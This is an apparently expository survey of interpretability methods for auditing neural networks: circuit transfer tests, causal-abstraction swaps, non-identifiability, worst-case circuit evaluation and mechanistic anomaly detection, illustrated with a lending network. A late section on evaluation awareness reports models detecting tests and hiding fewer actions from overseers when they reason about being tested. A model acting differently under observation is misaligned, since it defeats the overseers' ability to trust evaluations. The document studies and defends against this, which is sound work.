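Arithmetic is a good test of these ideas because schoolchildren learn one procedure that works for every sum. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that language models instead use what they called a "bag of heuristics". This is a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the answer, such as a range of values, a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two identical numbers.

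To see how such rules can produce an exact answer, suppose that for 152 + 92, one neuron supports every answer between 200 and 290, another every answer that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, a third every answer whose middle digit is 4, and a fourth every even answer. Many numbers fit one or two of these patterns, but only 244 fits all four, so it gets the most support.

Another sum would activate other neurons, so at the level of neurons the mechanism changes from case to case. We can also describe the whole collection as one procedure, in which every neuron whose pattern fits the sum adds its support and the answer with the most support wins. That description covers every sum, but we can't tell from it whether the model has the right neurons for an untested sum. If the model used the school procedure, a few successful tests of carrying would tell us much more about untested sums.

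Later work suggests that the neurons may be more organized than a loose collection. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes that some of them are parts of circuits that each handle one digit of the answer. An answer that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 must end in 4 or 9, so a neuron that responds to this remainder may be helping to determine the last digit. A neuron that responds to answers from 200 to 290 may be helping to determine the hundreds digit. This would fit the separate paths for size and last digit that Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Modular Arithmetic* bases its proposal on a small exploratory look at individual neurons and presents the evidence as preliminary.

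*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) examines whether a model uses the same neurons when the same sum appears in symbols, in Python code or in a word problem. The researchers ranked the neurons in three Llama models separately for each format. The rankings agreed best when they kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. The shared neurons also tended to respond to the same kinds of pattern in all three formats.

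Naganna and colleagues then looked for arithmetic problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction. They concluded that the failures came from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

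The result is good evidence that the formats share neurons late in the calculation, but it is less conclusive about how the model arrives at the answer. The copied activations came from a successful run on the same numbers, so they may have carried a nearly finished answer into the failed run. The researchers also left the attention heads and all the early layers intact when they tested whether the shared neurons were enough by themselves. They cite 2025 work on a pathway that brings the numbers to the end of a simple prompt, where the model produces its answer. That pathway failed on word problems and code. A model could therefore read a sum differently depending on the format and still finish it with the same neurons.

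### Different high-level models for different inputs

Grouping cases by components shows which ones may differ, but it doesn't give an algorithm for any of them. Pîslar and colleagues start with several candidate algorithms and look for the inputs on which each one describes what the network does.

The idea goes back to the 2021 experiments on BERT, in which Geiger and colleagues searched for the largest set of tested examples on which a high-level model held without exception. They drew each example as a point and connected two points if swapping the chosen activations between them, in both directions, gave the answers the high-level model predicted. A set in which every pair is connected is called a *clique*, so they were looking for the largest clique.

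Suppose we test one algorithm on four inputs, A, B, C and D. Swaps succeed in both directions for the pairs AB, AC, BC and AD, but in only one direction for BD and CD. The largest clique is A, B and C, because every swap among them succeeds. We can claim either that the algorithm describes these three inputs perfectly or that it describes all four with 83% accuracy, since 10 of the 12 swaps succeed.

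Pîslar and colleagues make this choice through an adjustable minimum accuracy, such as 100% or 80%. For each candidate algorithm, a program looks for the largest group of inputs on which the algorithm reaches that accuracy. The program assigns the largest of these groups to its algorithm, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no candidate is accurate enough. Any inputs left over go to the trivial model, which does not specify any internal steps. The share of inputs assigned to candidate algorithms measures how much the combined explanation covers.

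A combined explanation can be quite readable. The paper's illustration for the network that adds X, Y and Z has three branches. The network adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is from 4 to 6, and adds all three at once if X is larger. The paper uses this example to explain the method and doesn't claim that GPT-2 works this way.

The combination that covered 88% of the true-or-false expressions was completely accurate on them. When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the required accuracy to 80%, every candidate covered all 64 inputs by itself. Anyone who accepted 80% could therefore have reported any one of the candidates as the network's single mechanism. Similarly, in the adding network, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required accuracy was between 90% and 100%, but not at 80%.

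The search assigns inputs to algorithms according to which swaps succeeded, so the groups can fit chance patterns in the results, especially when the groups are small. A group with a single input always passes, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. This weakness matters more for an audit than for a laboratory study. Pîslar and colleagues could test every pair of inputs, since their tasks had only 1,000 and 64 inputs. For loan applications, the auditor would have to turn the groups into a stated rule, such as "the network uses the second algorithm when the applicant has no credit history", and then test that rule on applications not used in the search.

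### A claim of one algorithm for all inputs

Researchers sometimes claim the opposite, that a network uses one algorithm throughout. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on arithmetic modulo 97, which works like the clock arithmetic that Neel Nanda's group analysed. They mainly wanted to explain why such networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn to solve new ones. In an appendix, they tested whether the circuit they found works on problems in general.

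Zhang and colleagues restored the circuit's activations on 1,000 randomly chosen problems and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer relative to another answer. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen components. Restoring the circuit had a clearly positive effect overall, while the effects of restoring random components centred on zero. They conclude that the circuit is "a general algorithm applied to all inputs" and not a lookup table memorised for some of them.

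The test shows that the circuit matters on a broad sample of problems and that the choice of examples did not create the effect. It doesn't establish that the circuit uses a single algorithm, because it measures how much the circuit helps, not which steps it takes. A circuit that calculated some answers and recalled others could raise the right answer's score on all 1,000 problems, just as the mixed circuit found by Rai and colleagues worked on both addition and entity binding. The comparison with random components doesn't settle this either, because any circuit that matters should outperform random components, whether it contains one mechanism or several.

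The network had trained on half of the possible problems, so it could have memorised their answers. Its high accuracy on the other half rules out a pure lookup table, but it could still have recalled some of the trained answers and calculated the rest. Comparing the circuit's effects on trained and untrained problems would test this better than pooling all 1,000 problems.

Other results in the paper favour a general method. By the end of training, the network's representations of the 97 numbers lay on a ring and relied on a few frequencies, much as in the network that Nanda's group described. But these patterns concern how the network represents numbers, and it could combine the same representations in more than one way. Ziqian Zhong's group had already found networks that ran several algorithms for modular addition at once.

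The sample could also miss exceptions. Addition has 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible problems. Even if all 1,000 sampled problems had shown a clear positive effect, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 0.3% of all problems, or about 28, lack it. If the network treated ten particular problems differently, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten.

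Sampling was also unnecessary, since a computer can run all 9,409 problems. Nanda's group had already checked its account on every input of a slightly larger task. With a score for each problem, Zhang and colleagues could have grouped the problems, found a circuit for each group and tested each circuit on the other groups. If every circuit had worked on every other group, that would have been much better evidence for one algorithm than an average effect, especially if they had also stated the algorithm's steps and tested them with swaps.

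## Telling a second mechanism from a second description of the first

An auditor who splits the cases into two groups and finds a circuit for each will nearly always get two different lists of edges. The network may use a different mechanism for each group, or the search may have produced two descriptions of the same mechanism.

Two different circuits can describe the same mechanism because networks often have spare routes. Suppose a network sends an applicant's income to the output along two edges, A and B, and either one is enough. A common search method removes edges one at a time and keeps an edge only if removing it changes the output. If the search tries A first, the output stays the same, so it drops A and then has to keep B. If it tries B first, it keeps A instead. Two runs can therefore give circuits with no edge in common, even though the network handled every applicant in the same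 way.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences between circuits reflect different mechanisms. They used a copying task and five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and the first five again. It should then produce the target word.

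Copying follows the same rule for rare and common words, but a network could still have learned two ways to do it. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in Pythia's training text. A fifth condition mixed the bands. The researchers searched for a circuit in each of five models under each condition, on three separate samples of prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

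The results at first suggested two mechanisms. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also had more edges. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of prompts right on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands got only 71.7% right on the rarer words.

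The researchers then tested what the extra edges did. They started with a strict core of edges that appeared under all five conditions. In the largest model, this core alone got about 12% of prompts right. Adding the edges particular to one band's circuit raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the other conditions. The second gain divided by the first, here 0.97, is the *transfer efficiency*. A value of 1 means that the edges help the other conditions as much as their own, and a value near 0 means that they help only their own. Transfer efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the five models, so edges that seemed to specialise in rare words helped with common words nearly as much.

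In every model above 70 million parameters, a looser core, made up of edges found under at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lacked. The smallest model copied correctly only 30% to 67% of the time, which made its estimates unstable. Repeated searches within one band also produced circuits with different edges but similar behaviour. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a circuit's edges turned up in all three searches, yet circuits performed about as well on each other's test prompts as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function *phantom specialization*.

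They also ran interchange interventions, copying the activations at the last word between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the answer changed to the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. But the best layer for these swaps was usually late, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model, and by then the activations may already contain the finished answer. The swaps show that the network stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but they are weaker evidence that it found the answer by the same steps.

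One difference between the bands did hold up. The models settled on their final answer later for rare words, at 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. This is consistent with the network using the same components for both, but it may contradict a claim that each step happens at the same layer.

A smaller study of a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence, gave a similar overall result, with transfer efficiency of 0.94 to 0.99. But unlike in the copying task, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and circuits for more common words transferred better in four of the five models. The lopsided transfer on the copying task therefore probably came from the size of the circuits.

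### Whether the tests could have found two mechanisms

A test that always gives the answer "one mechanism" would have produced the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a *positive control*, a case they knew had two mechanisms. They trained ten small networks on prompts that began with one of two cues. After one cue, the network had to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and answer with the token that followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

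Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads from the last three layers damaged copying but left the memorised table intact, while removing the feed-forward blocks did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew, before searching for a circuit, that these six networks used different components for the two rules. Their usual search and transfer tests then detected the difference in all six.

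| Measure | Copying, words split by frequency | Two known rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits from the same condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of circuits from different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency between conditions | 0.81 to 0.97 | −0.06 |

The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the result for word frequency much more convincing. However, the control was an easy case because the two rules used different kinds of component, whereas a second mechanism in a lender's model might share most of its components with the first. The researchers acknowledge that their control doesn't show whether the tests would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a large language model.

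The tests can also miss small effects. For the tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band, that advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. If a lender's network decided one applicant in a hundred by another mechanism, a circuit that missed this mechanism would lose at most 1 percentage point of accuracy, which the test would probably not detect.

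The researchers found a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points when edges were tested on their own band. They attribute it to disabling the other edges by substituting values from a scrambled prompt. When they used zeros instead, the advantage almost disappeared, but the three largest models also dropped to near-chance accuracy, which left little to measure. With average values, the advantage was not statistically significant, but transfer efficiency in the largest model fell to 0.66. The advantage could be an artefact, but these checks don't settle whether it is.

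The search left two finer levels of description untested. It treated each edge the same way at every word position, so it could not detect whether the network used the same edge at different positions for rare and common words. It also treated each component as a whole, so it would miss differences like the one Franco and colleagues found in the signals reaching a single attention head. The finding of one mechanism therefore applies only to whole components and the edges between them.

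### Testing edges or whole components

A coarser test can hide a second mechanism. Suppose attention head H sends its output to two later components, P and Q, and a circuit contains only the edge from H to P. In an *edge-level* evaluation, the researcher keeps that edge and disables the one from H to Q. In a *source-level* evaluation, the researcher keeps both edges, because H is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

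If the network uses the edge from H to P for one group of applicants and the edge from H to Q for another, the first group's circuit should fail on the second group. The circuit may still pass a source-level evaluation, because that evaluation leaves the edge from H to Q working even though the edge isn't part of the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing the strict core both ways. Its accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, where it went from about 12% to about 97%. An auditor who saw only the 97% figure would think the core explained nearly everything. The transfer tests above are all edge-level.

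### How transfer can succeed in one study and fail in another

Rai and colleagues found many circuits that failed to transfer between variants of one task. This doesn't contradict the results for word frequency, because the two studies varied the inputs in different ways. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the rule and the layout of the prompt unchanged. Some of Rai and colleagues' variants changed what the model had to do, since a sentence with three people gives it more to keep track of than a sentence with two.

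Changing the layout doesn't always matter. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten filler words from the copying task, transfer efficiency between the short and long versions was 96.7% in one model.

The studies also interpret one-way transfer differently. The largest Pythia model would probably count as a one-way case by Rai and colleagues' standard, since its circuits for common words did worse on rare words. But the extra edges in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words, so they seem to have made the circuit more complete without adding a separate mechanism.

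In the three-unit lending network, one-way transfer reveals an exception. The circuit for codes 0 to 9 contains h1 and h2, and the circuit for code 10 also contains h3. The smaller circuit fails at code 10, but the larger one works at every code because h3 stays at zero below code 10. An extra part that helps only one group is evidence of a separate mechanism. If it helped every group, it would suggest that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

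### Several explanations that all pass

Several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests, even within one group of cases. Researchers call this *non-identifiability*, a statistical term for when the data fit more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied it in networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

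One study found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer on every test input on its own. The units of each circuit could be read as logical operations in an average of 536 consistent ways. To see how this can happen, suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are true. The unit computes "or" if we count any activation above 0.25 as true, but "and" if we count only those above 0.75.

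Starting from an algorithm didn't give a unique answer either. Exclusive or can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same result through different intermediate steps. Méloux's group found that two candidate algorithms both passed every swap, in a total of 159 different placements within the network.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

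The group also asks whether this matters, since an explanation may be useful if it correctly predicts what the network will do. For an audit, the choice between two explanations often doesn't matter if both predict the same decision for every applicant and for every change the auditor might make. But an auditor who fits one explanation to homeowners and another to tenants may report two mechanisms, even though either explanation would have fitted both groups. Testing every explanation on every group prevents this mistake. If two explanations fit all the applicants tested so far but disagree about some other possible applicant, the auditor can run that applicant through the network and see which prediction is right.

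### Translations that make any algorithm fit

Swapping activations has a similar weakness, because the result depends on how freely the search may translate activations into an algorithm's variables. A 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues states that if the translation is unrestricted, practically any algorithm matches any network that solves the task.

The proof relies on two main assumptions. The first is that a network never produces exactly the same activations for two different inputs, so a translation can identify the input from its activations and look up whatever value the algorithm would have computed. The second is that some pattern of activations exists for every possible output, so after a swap the translation can set the activations to a pattern that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The translation then carries out the algorithm, while the network only supplies activations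 that identify the input and the final answer.

If researchers allow complicated translations, a perfect score may mean nothing. Allowing only simple ones, such as rotations, avoids this problem but may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and there is no agreed rule for how much flexibility is right.

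In their experiments, flexible translations matched an algorithm for the indirect object task even to small Pythia models that can't do the task. But the match failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared during the search. An auditor should therefore hold back whole categories of case, such as all the applications from certain branches or years, as well as a random sample.

Other researchers restrict the translation. Geiger and colleagues describe *constructive abstraction*, a strict version of causal abstraction in which each variable of the algorithm has its own separate set of units in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this separation is needed because agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention may not show where each variable is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations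 Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compares mechanisms between networks, allows only linear translations that can't magnify differences between activations. Even so, it notes that more than one translation can link the same network and algorithm.

Linear translations can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a search can join two unrelated parts of a network and make them look like one variable.

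An invented network for adding two-digit numbers shows how this works. One of its activations, c, is 1 if the sum needs a carry and 0 otherwise, but the network never uses it. Another activation, t, is 0 on every real sum, and the network adds 10·t to its answer. Suppose the search describes these two activations by the coordinates c and r = t − c, and swaps c while leaving r alone. The base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, so c is 1, t is 0 and r is −1. The source is 18 + 11, which doesn't, so its c is 0. The swap sets c to 0 and keeps r at −1, so t = r + c = −1, and the network's answer falls from 91 to 81, as the "carry the one" algorithm predicts. Every other swap of c would also match the algorithm, even though the network doesn't use c when it adds real numbers.

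Sutter and colleagues found a similar false match for the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, using a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation. This translation passed the swap tests far better than a rotation did. When they removed the two dimensions of activation it used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model didn't depend on the supposed variable, but it is not conclusive, because networks can compensate for missing parts.

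They also mapped how the output changed as they moved the activations in those two dimensions. The activations for sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, but the answer changed by 10 only when the activations moved at right angles to it. They found a different pattern for a variable the model did use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. There, each input's activations already lay in the region that produced its output.

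Another check is to test a hypothesis that ought to be false. The same kind of search linked the carry signal to changes other than 10. In a Pythia model, it also linked the gender of a sentence's subject to whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. If an auditor's search can "find" randomly assigned shoe sizes, which the lender never collected, as easily as applicants' debt, a high score for debt is weak evidence.

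### A decision procedure

To compare two groups of cases, an auditor can combine these tests as follows.

1. State the level of description, the range of cases and the smallest difference in behaviour that would matter.
2. Search for each group's circuit several times on different samples, and keep the edges that recur in most runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more.
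3. Test each circuit on the other group at edge level. If transfer works in only one direction, add the larger circuit's extra edges to the shared core and see which group benefits.
4. State an algorithm and test it with swaps within and between groups, at a layer before the answer is complete. Use a simple translation and held-back categories of case. Repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network and with a hypothesis that should be false, and check that removing the supposed variable affects the decisions.
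5. Run the same tests on a network that is known to use two rules.

The algorithm in step 4 must not contain a branch for each group, because an algorithm with such branches could describe two mechanisms as one. The table gives the verdict for each combination of results.

| Circuits | Transfer between groups | Swaps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar or different | Works both ways | One algorithm fits both groups | One mechanism |
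| Different | Works one way; extra edges help both groups | One algorithm fits both groups | One mechanism |
| Different | Works one way; extra edges help only their own group | Each group needs its own algorithm | Several |
| Different | Fails both ways | Each group needs its own algorithm | Several |
| Different | Fails both ways | One algorithm fits both groups | Undecided |
| Similar or different | Works both ways | Each group needs its own algorithm | Undecided |
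| Any | Any | No algorithm fits even one group | Undecided |

Any combination not listed is also undecided. A difference between circuits is never enough to decide the verdict, because two searches on the same kind of data can disagree about most of the edges. A verdict of one mechanism also requires that the tests found both rules in step 5 and could have detected the difference named in step 1.

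Failed transfer does not always settle whether two units are separate mechanisms, as h1 and h2 in the lending network show. Neither unit alone reproduces the scores of the other unit's applicants, but at codes 0 to 9 swapping both together always gives the decision that the subtraction rule predicts. The two units are one mechanism for decisions but two for points per unit of income, so the auditor has to answer the question at the level stated in step 1.

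If transfer works but each group needs its own algorithm, the groups may use the same edges to carry different signals, so the auditor should repeat the comparison at a finer level.

By this procedure, the copying results support one mechanism at the level of components and edges. This conclusion covers the four larger Pythia models and differences large enough for the tests to detect, and swaps at an earlier layer would strengthen it. Rai and colleagues found seven pairs in which transfer failed in both directions, which would count as several mechanisms if each variant also needed its own algorithm. Their 86 pairs with transfer in only one direction remain undecided until someone tests which variant the extra edges help.

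The auditor will conclude that the lending network uses several mechanisms to make decisions if they compare applicants with code 10 to the rest, but one mechanism if the sample contains no such applicants.

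## Finding the rare case that is decided another way

A sample can reveal code 10 only if it includes an applicant who has it. Suppose the exception affects one application in 10,000. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 misses it is

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905

so about nine audits in ten would include no such case. For a 95% chance of including one, the auditor needs about 30,000 cases, because 0.9999^30,000 is just under 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the required sample is 3 divided by the rate of the exception.

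The number is slightly lower when the auditor draws from a fixed set of files. If a lender decided 50,000 applications last year and five had code 10, the auditor would have to draw about 22,500 files, or 45% of them.

Even a sample that includes such a case may not reveal the exception. The lending network would have approved some applicants with code 10 anyway, because their income exceeded their debt. If the exception changes the decision for only one in five of the applicants it applies to, an auditor who looks only at decisions is searching for one case in 50,000 and needs a sample of about 150,000.

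The search is much easier if the auditor suspects the right field. Resubmitting one narrowly refused application under each of the other ten branch codes is certain to expose the exception. An exception that depends on a combination of fields is harder to find. The tax-audit score that Kroll and colleagues imagined singled people out by postal code, gender and birth month. With 1,000 postal codes and two genders, there are 24,000 combinations, and the auditor would first have to guess which three fields to combine.

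Large samples are a problem mainly when each check takes a lot of work, such as when a person has to read the file. If the auditor has an explanation that predicts the network's score, a computer can compare the predicted and actual scores on all 50,000 logged applications and list the ones where they differ most. In the lending network, the formula h1 − 2·h2 would be wrong by ten points for every applicant with code 10 and exactly right for everyone else.

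### Testing a circuit on its worst cases

Researchers have tested published circuits in a similar way. Most earlier work measured how well a circuit matched the full network on average. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which the two differed most. They tested three circuits:

- the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small
- a "greater-than" circuit, also in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year
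- a "docstring" circuit in a four-layer model, which names the next parameter in the description of a Python function

For each circuit, they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs, which supplied the values outside the circuit, to make a million pairs. They then compared the circuit's probabilities for the next word with those of the full network, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the sum, over all possible words w, of

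M(w) · ln(M(w) / C(w))

where M(w) is the probability from the full network and C(w) the probability from the circuit. The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly. If the full network is certain of a word, a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of about 0.7%. A divergence of 14.6 means a probability of about one in two million.

| Circuit | Average, any replacement | Largest, any replacement | Average, matched replacement | Largest, matched replacement |
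|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The worst failures came from ordinary sentences. After "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the full network strongly predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs for this task involved a kiss or a necklace, although the sentences used eight different objects. The researchers suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit may be inactive in most sentences and become active when the object is romantic, which would make those sentences a hidden exception.

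The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The four pairs with a kiss all used the same sentence, and four others among the ten worst involved a basketball. When the researchers grouped all the pairs by object, the results were especially bad for "kiss" and "necklace", but also for some combinations of other objects and places. They did not identify the parts responsible.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its top prediction matched the full network's. Those pairs were also easy to explain, because few years are possible after 1694, while the replacement values came from a year ending in 01, after which almost any number is allowed.

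One objection is that the test was too harsh, because the researchers who found these circuits had used replacement inputs that closely matched the original. In the indirect object task, for example, they kept the object and the place the same. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published explanation of that circuit doesn't depend on the object or the place, so changing them shouldn't matter. They also repeated the test with matched replacements, and the last two columns of the table show the results.

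With matched replacements, the average divergence fell by almost 90% for the indirect object circuit, so the objection explains most of the high average. It doesn't explain the worst cases, because the largest divergence fell by only 40% and the circuit still chose "Jacob" where the full network chose "Stephen". The method of replacement affects other results too. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work in which different combinations of method and measure each found a different part of the indirect object circuit, and none found all of it.

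### How many cases bound the bad ones

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many cases a tester needs to put a limit on bad performance. Suppose we want a number that the divergence stays below in at least 95% of all cases. The 95th percentile of a random sample is a poor choice, because it will be too low about half the time. They therefore use a slightly higher value, such as the sample's 96th percentile. With 1,282 independent cases, there is a 95% chance that this value is at least as high as the true 95th percentile.

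A smaller sample can give the same confidence with a looser limit. With 59 cases, the limit can be the largest value in the sample, because the chance that all 59 fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5%.

Neither limit covers the worst 5% of cases, which could easily include an exception affecting one application in 10,000. The auditor again needs about 30,000 independent cases to use the largest divergence in the sample as a limit for 99.99% of cases. Reusing inputs doesn't help much. The million pairs came from only 1,000 inputs and 1,000 replacements, and the researchers suggest treating them as 1,000 independent samples for this purpose.

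### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

A network's mistakes are another group of cases that an average can hide. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the hand-made circuit for the indirect object task and three found by automatic methods. When they replaced everything outside each circuit with average values, all four circuits chose the same name as GPT-2 Small on at least 97.3% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong.

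The hand-made circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's mistakes. This failure barely affects the average because the model rarely makes mistakes on this task (only 225 in one set of 26,000 prompts).

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, however. On a set of difficult science questions, the model Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples that the researchers used to find a circuit. A circuit with 1% of the edges preserved 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Part of this gap probably arises because mistakes tend to be close calls, which a small change can flip. When the researchers compared mistakes with equally close right answers, several gaps on the science questions shrank, but the gaps on the indirect object task remained.

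They then searched for the missing parts. Adding 63 combinations of an attention head and a word position to the hand-made circuit raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.41 percentage points. So the original circuit had left out parts that influenced many of those mistakes. An auditor investigating a wrongly refused loan could have the same problem, because a circuit that approves the applicant can't explain why the network refused.

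### When the model can recognise a test

The sampling arithmetic holds only if the network treats a test case as it would a real one. If its exception applies only outside tests, the auditor could submit a million invented applications without seeing it. Some vehicle computers were programmed to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. A language model might detect a test from cues in its input, such as applicants whose details are too tidy or a prompt that lacks the usual attachments.

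*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in twelve models. They showed each model transcripts of chats and coding work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked it up to five yes-or-no questions about where each transcript came from. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

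The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

These figures depend partly on the researchers' method. About 11% of the variation in scores was explained by which model had written the real-use transcript, and every model tested rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Li and colleagues partly corrected for the writer's effect. Using a fixed set of questions could also lower a model's measured AUC by up to 0.08, so they chose questions for each model separately.

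The benchmark measures what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. There is some evidence that models do both. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer actions that they hid from their overseers when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and could take more when that reasoning was removed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

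A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also reports that simple probes on the activations of all six models studied could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Like any probe result, this shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

Some tests can't be made to look like real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks for which models are probably not yet used. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

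Having thousands of real cases helps someone auditing loan decisions. If the auditor reruns an application exactly as the lender logged it, the network receives the same input as before, so nothing in it can reveal the test. The network may recognise a test when the auditor edits applications or invents applicants. The lender can remove many of the cues by mixing these into its normal queue with the usual template and documents. The auditor can also use the benchmark's method and ask the network to tell the test applications from real ones. If it can, the auditor should make them more realistic before relying on the results.

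### Flagging decisions that look different inside

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* checks the processing behind each decision, so it doesn't rely on a sample that happens to include the exception. The auditor starts with a *trusted set* of cases on which they accept that the network works normally. A detector then compares every new case with this set and flags those that the network seems to process differently. The auditor doesn't have to know beforehand what the exception is or how the usual mechanism works.

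A simple detector records the average and spread of the activations over the trusted set, then measures how far a new case's activations lie from the average. A common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*. For a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several activations, it also accounts for how they usually vary together. In the lending network, h3 is zero for every trusted applicant with a code from 0 to 9, so any applicant with a positive h3 would stand out.

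Someone who controls the network's training or inputs can defeat detectors that rely on activations by making the activations look normal when the network makes an exceptional decision.

### A detector that changes the weights slightly

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare cases in another way. If two cases depend on the same weights, small changes to those weights should affect both. Their method builds on *influence functions*, which statisticians use to estimate how much one example affects a model's behaviour on another. It has six steps:

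1. Split the trusted cases into two groups, one to guide the changes to the weights and one for comparison.
2. Record the network's own answer to each comparison case and each new case. The method doesn't need to know the right answer.
3. Change all the weights slightly and at random, many times over. The first group of trusted cases and a pull towards the original weights keep the altered networks close to the original.
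4. After each change, measure how far the altered network has moved from its original answer on every case. This gives each case a series of numbers.
5. Calculate the correlation between the series for a new case and the series for each comparison case.
6. Combine these correlations into one score, for example by averaging them, and flag the new case if the score is low.

A simplified version for the lending network changes only two weights, the 1 on h1 and the 10 on h3, and tracks the score directly. The applicant (2, 5, 10) has an h2 of 3 and an h3 of 1. Since the weight on h2 stays at −2, this applicant scores −6 plus the weight on h3.

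| Weight on h1 | Weight on h3 | Trusted applicant (5, 2, 3) | New applicant (7, 3, 4) | New applicant (2, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 10.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 1.1 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

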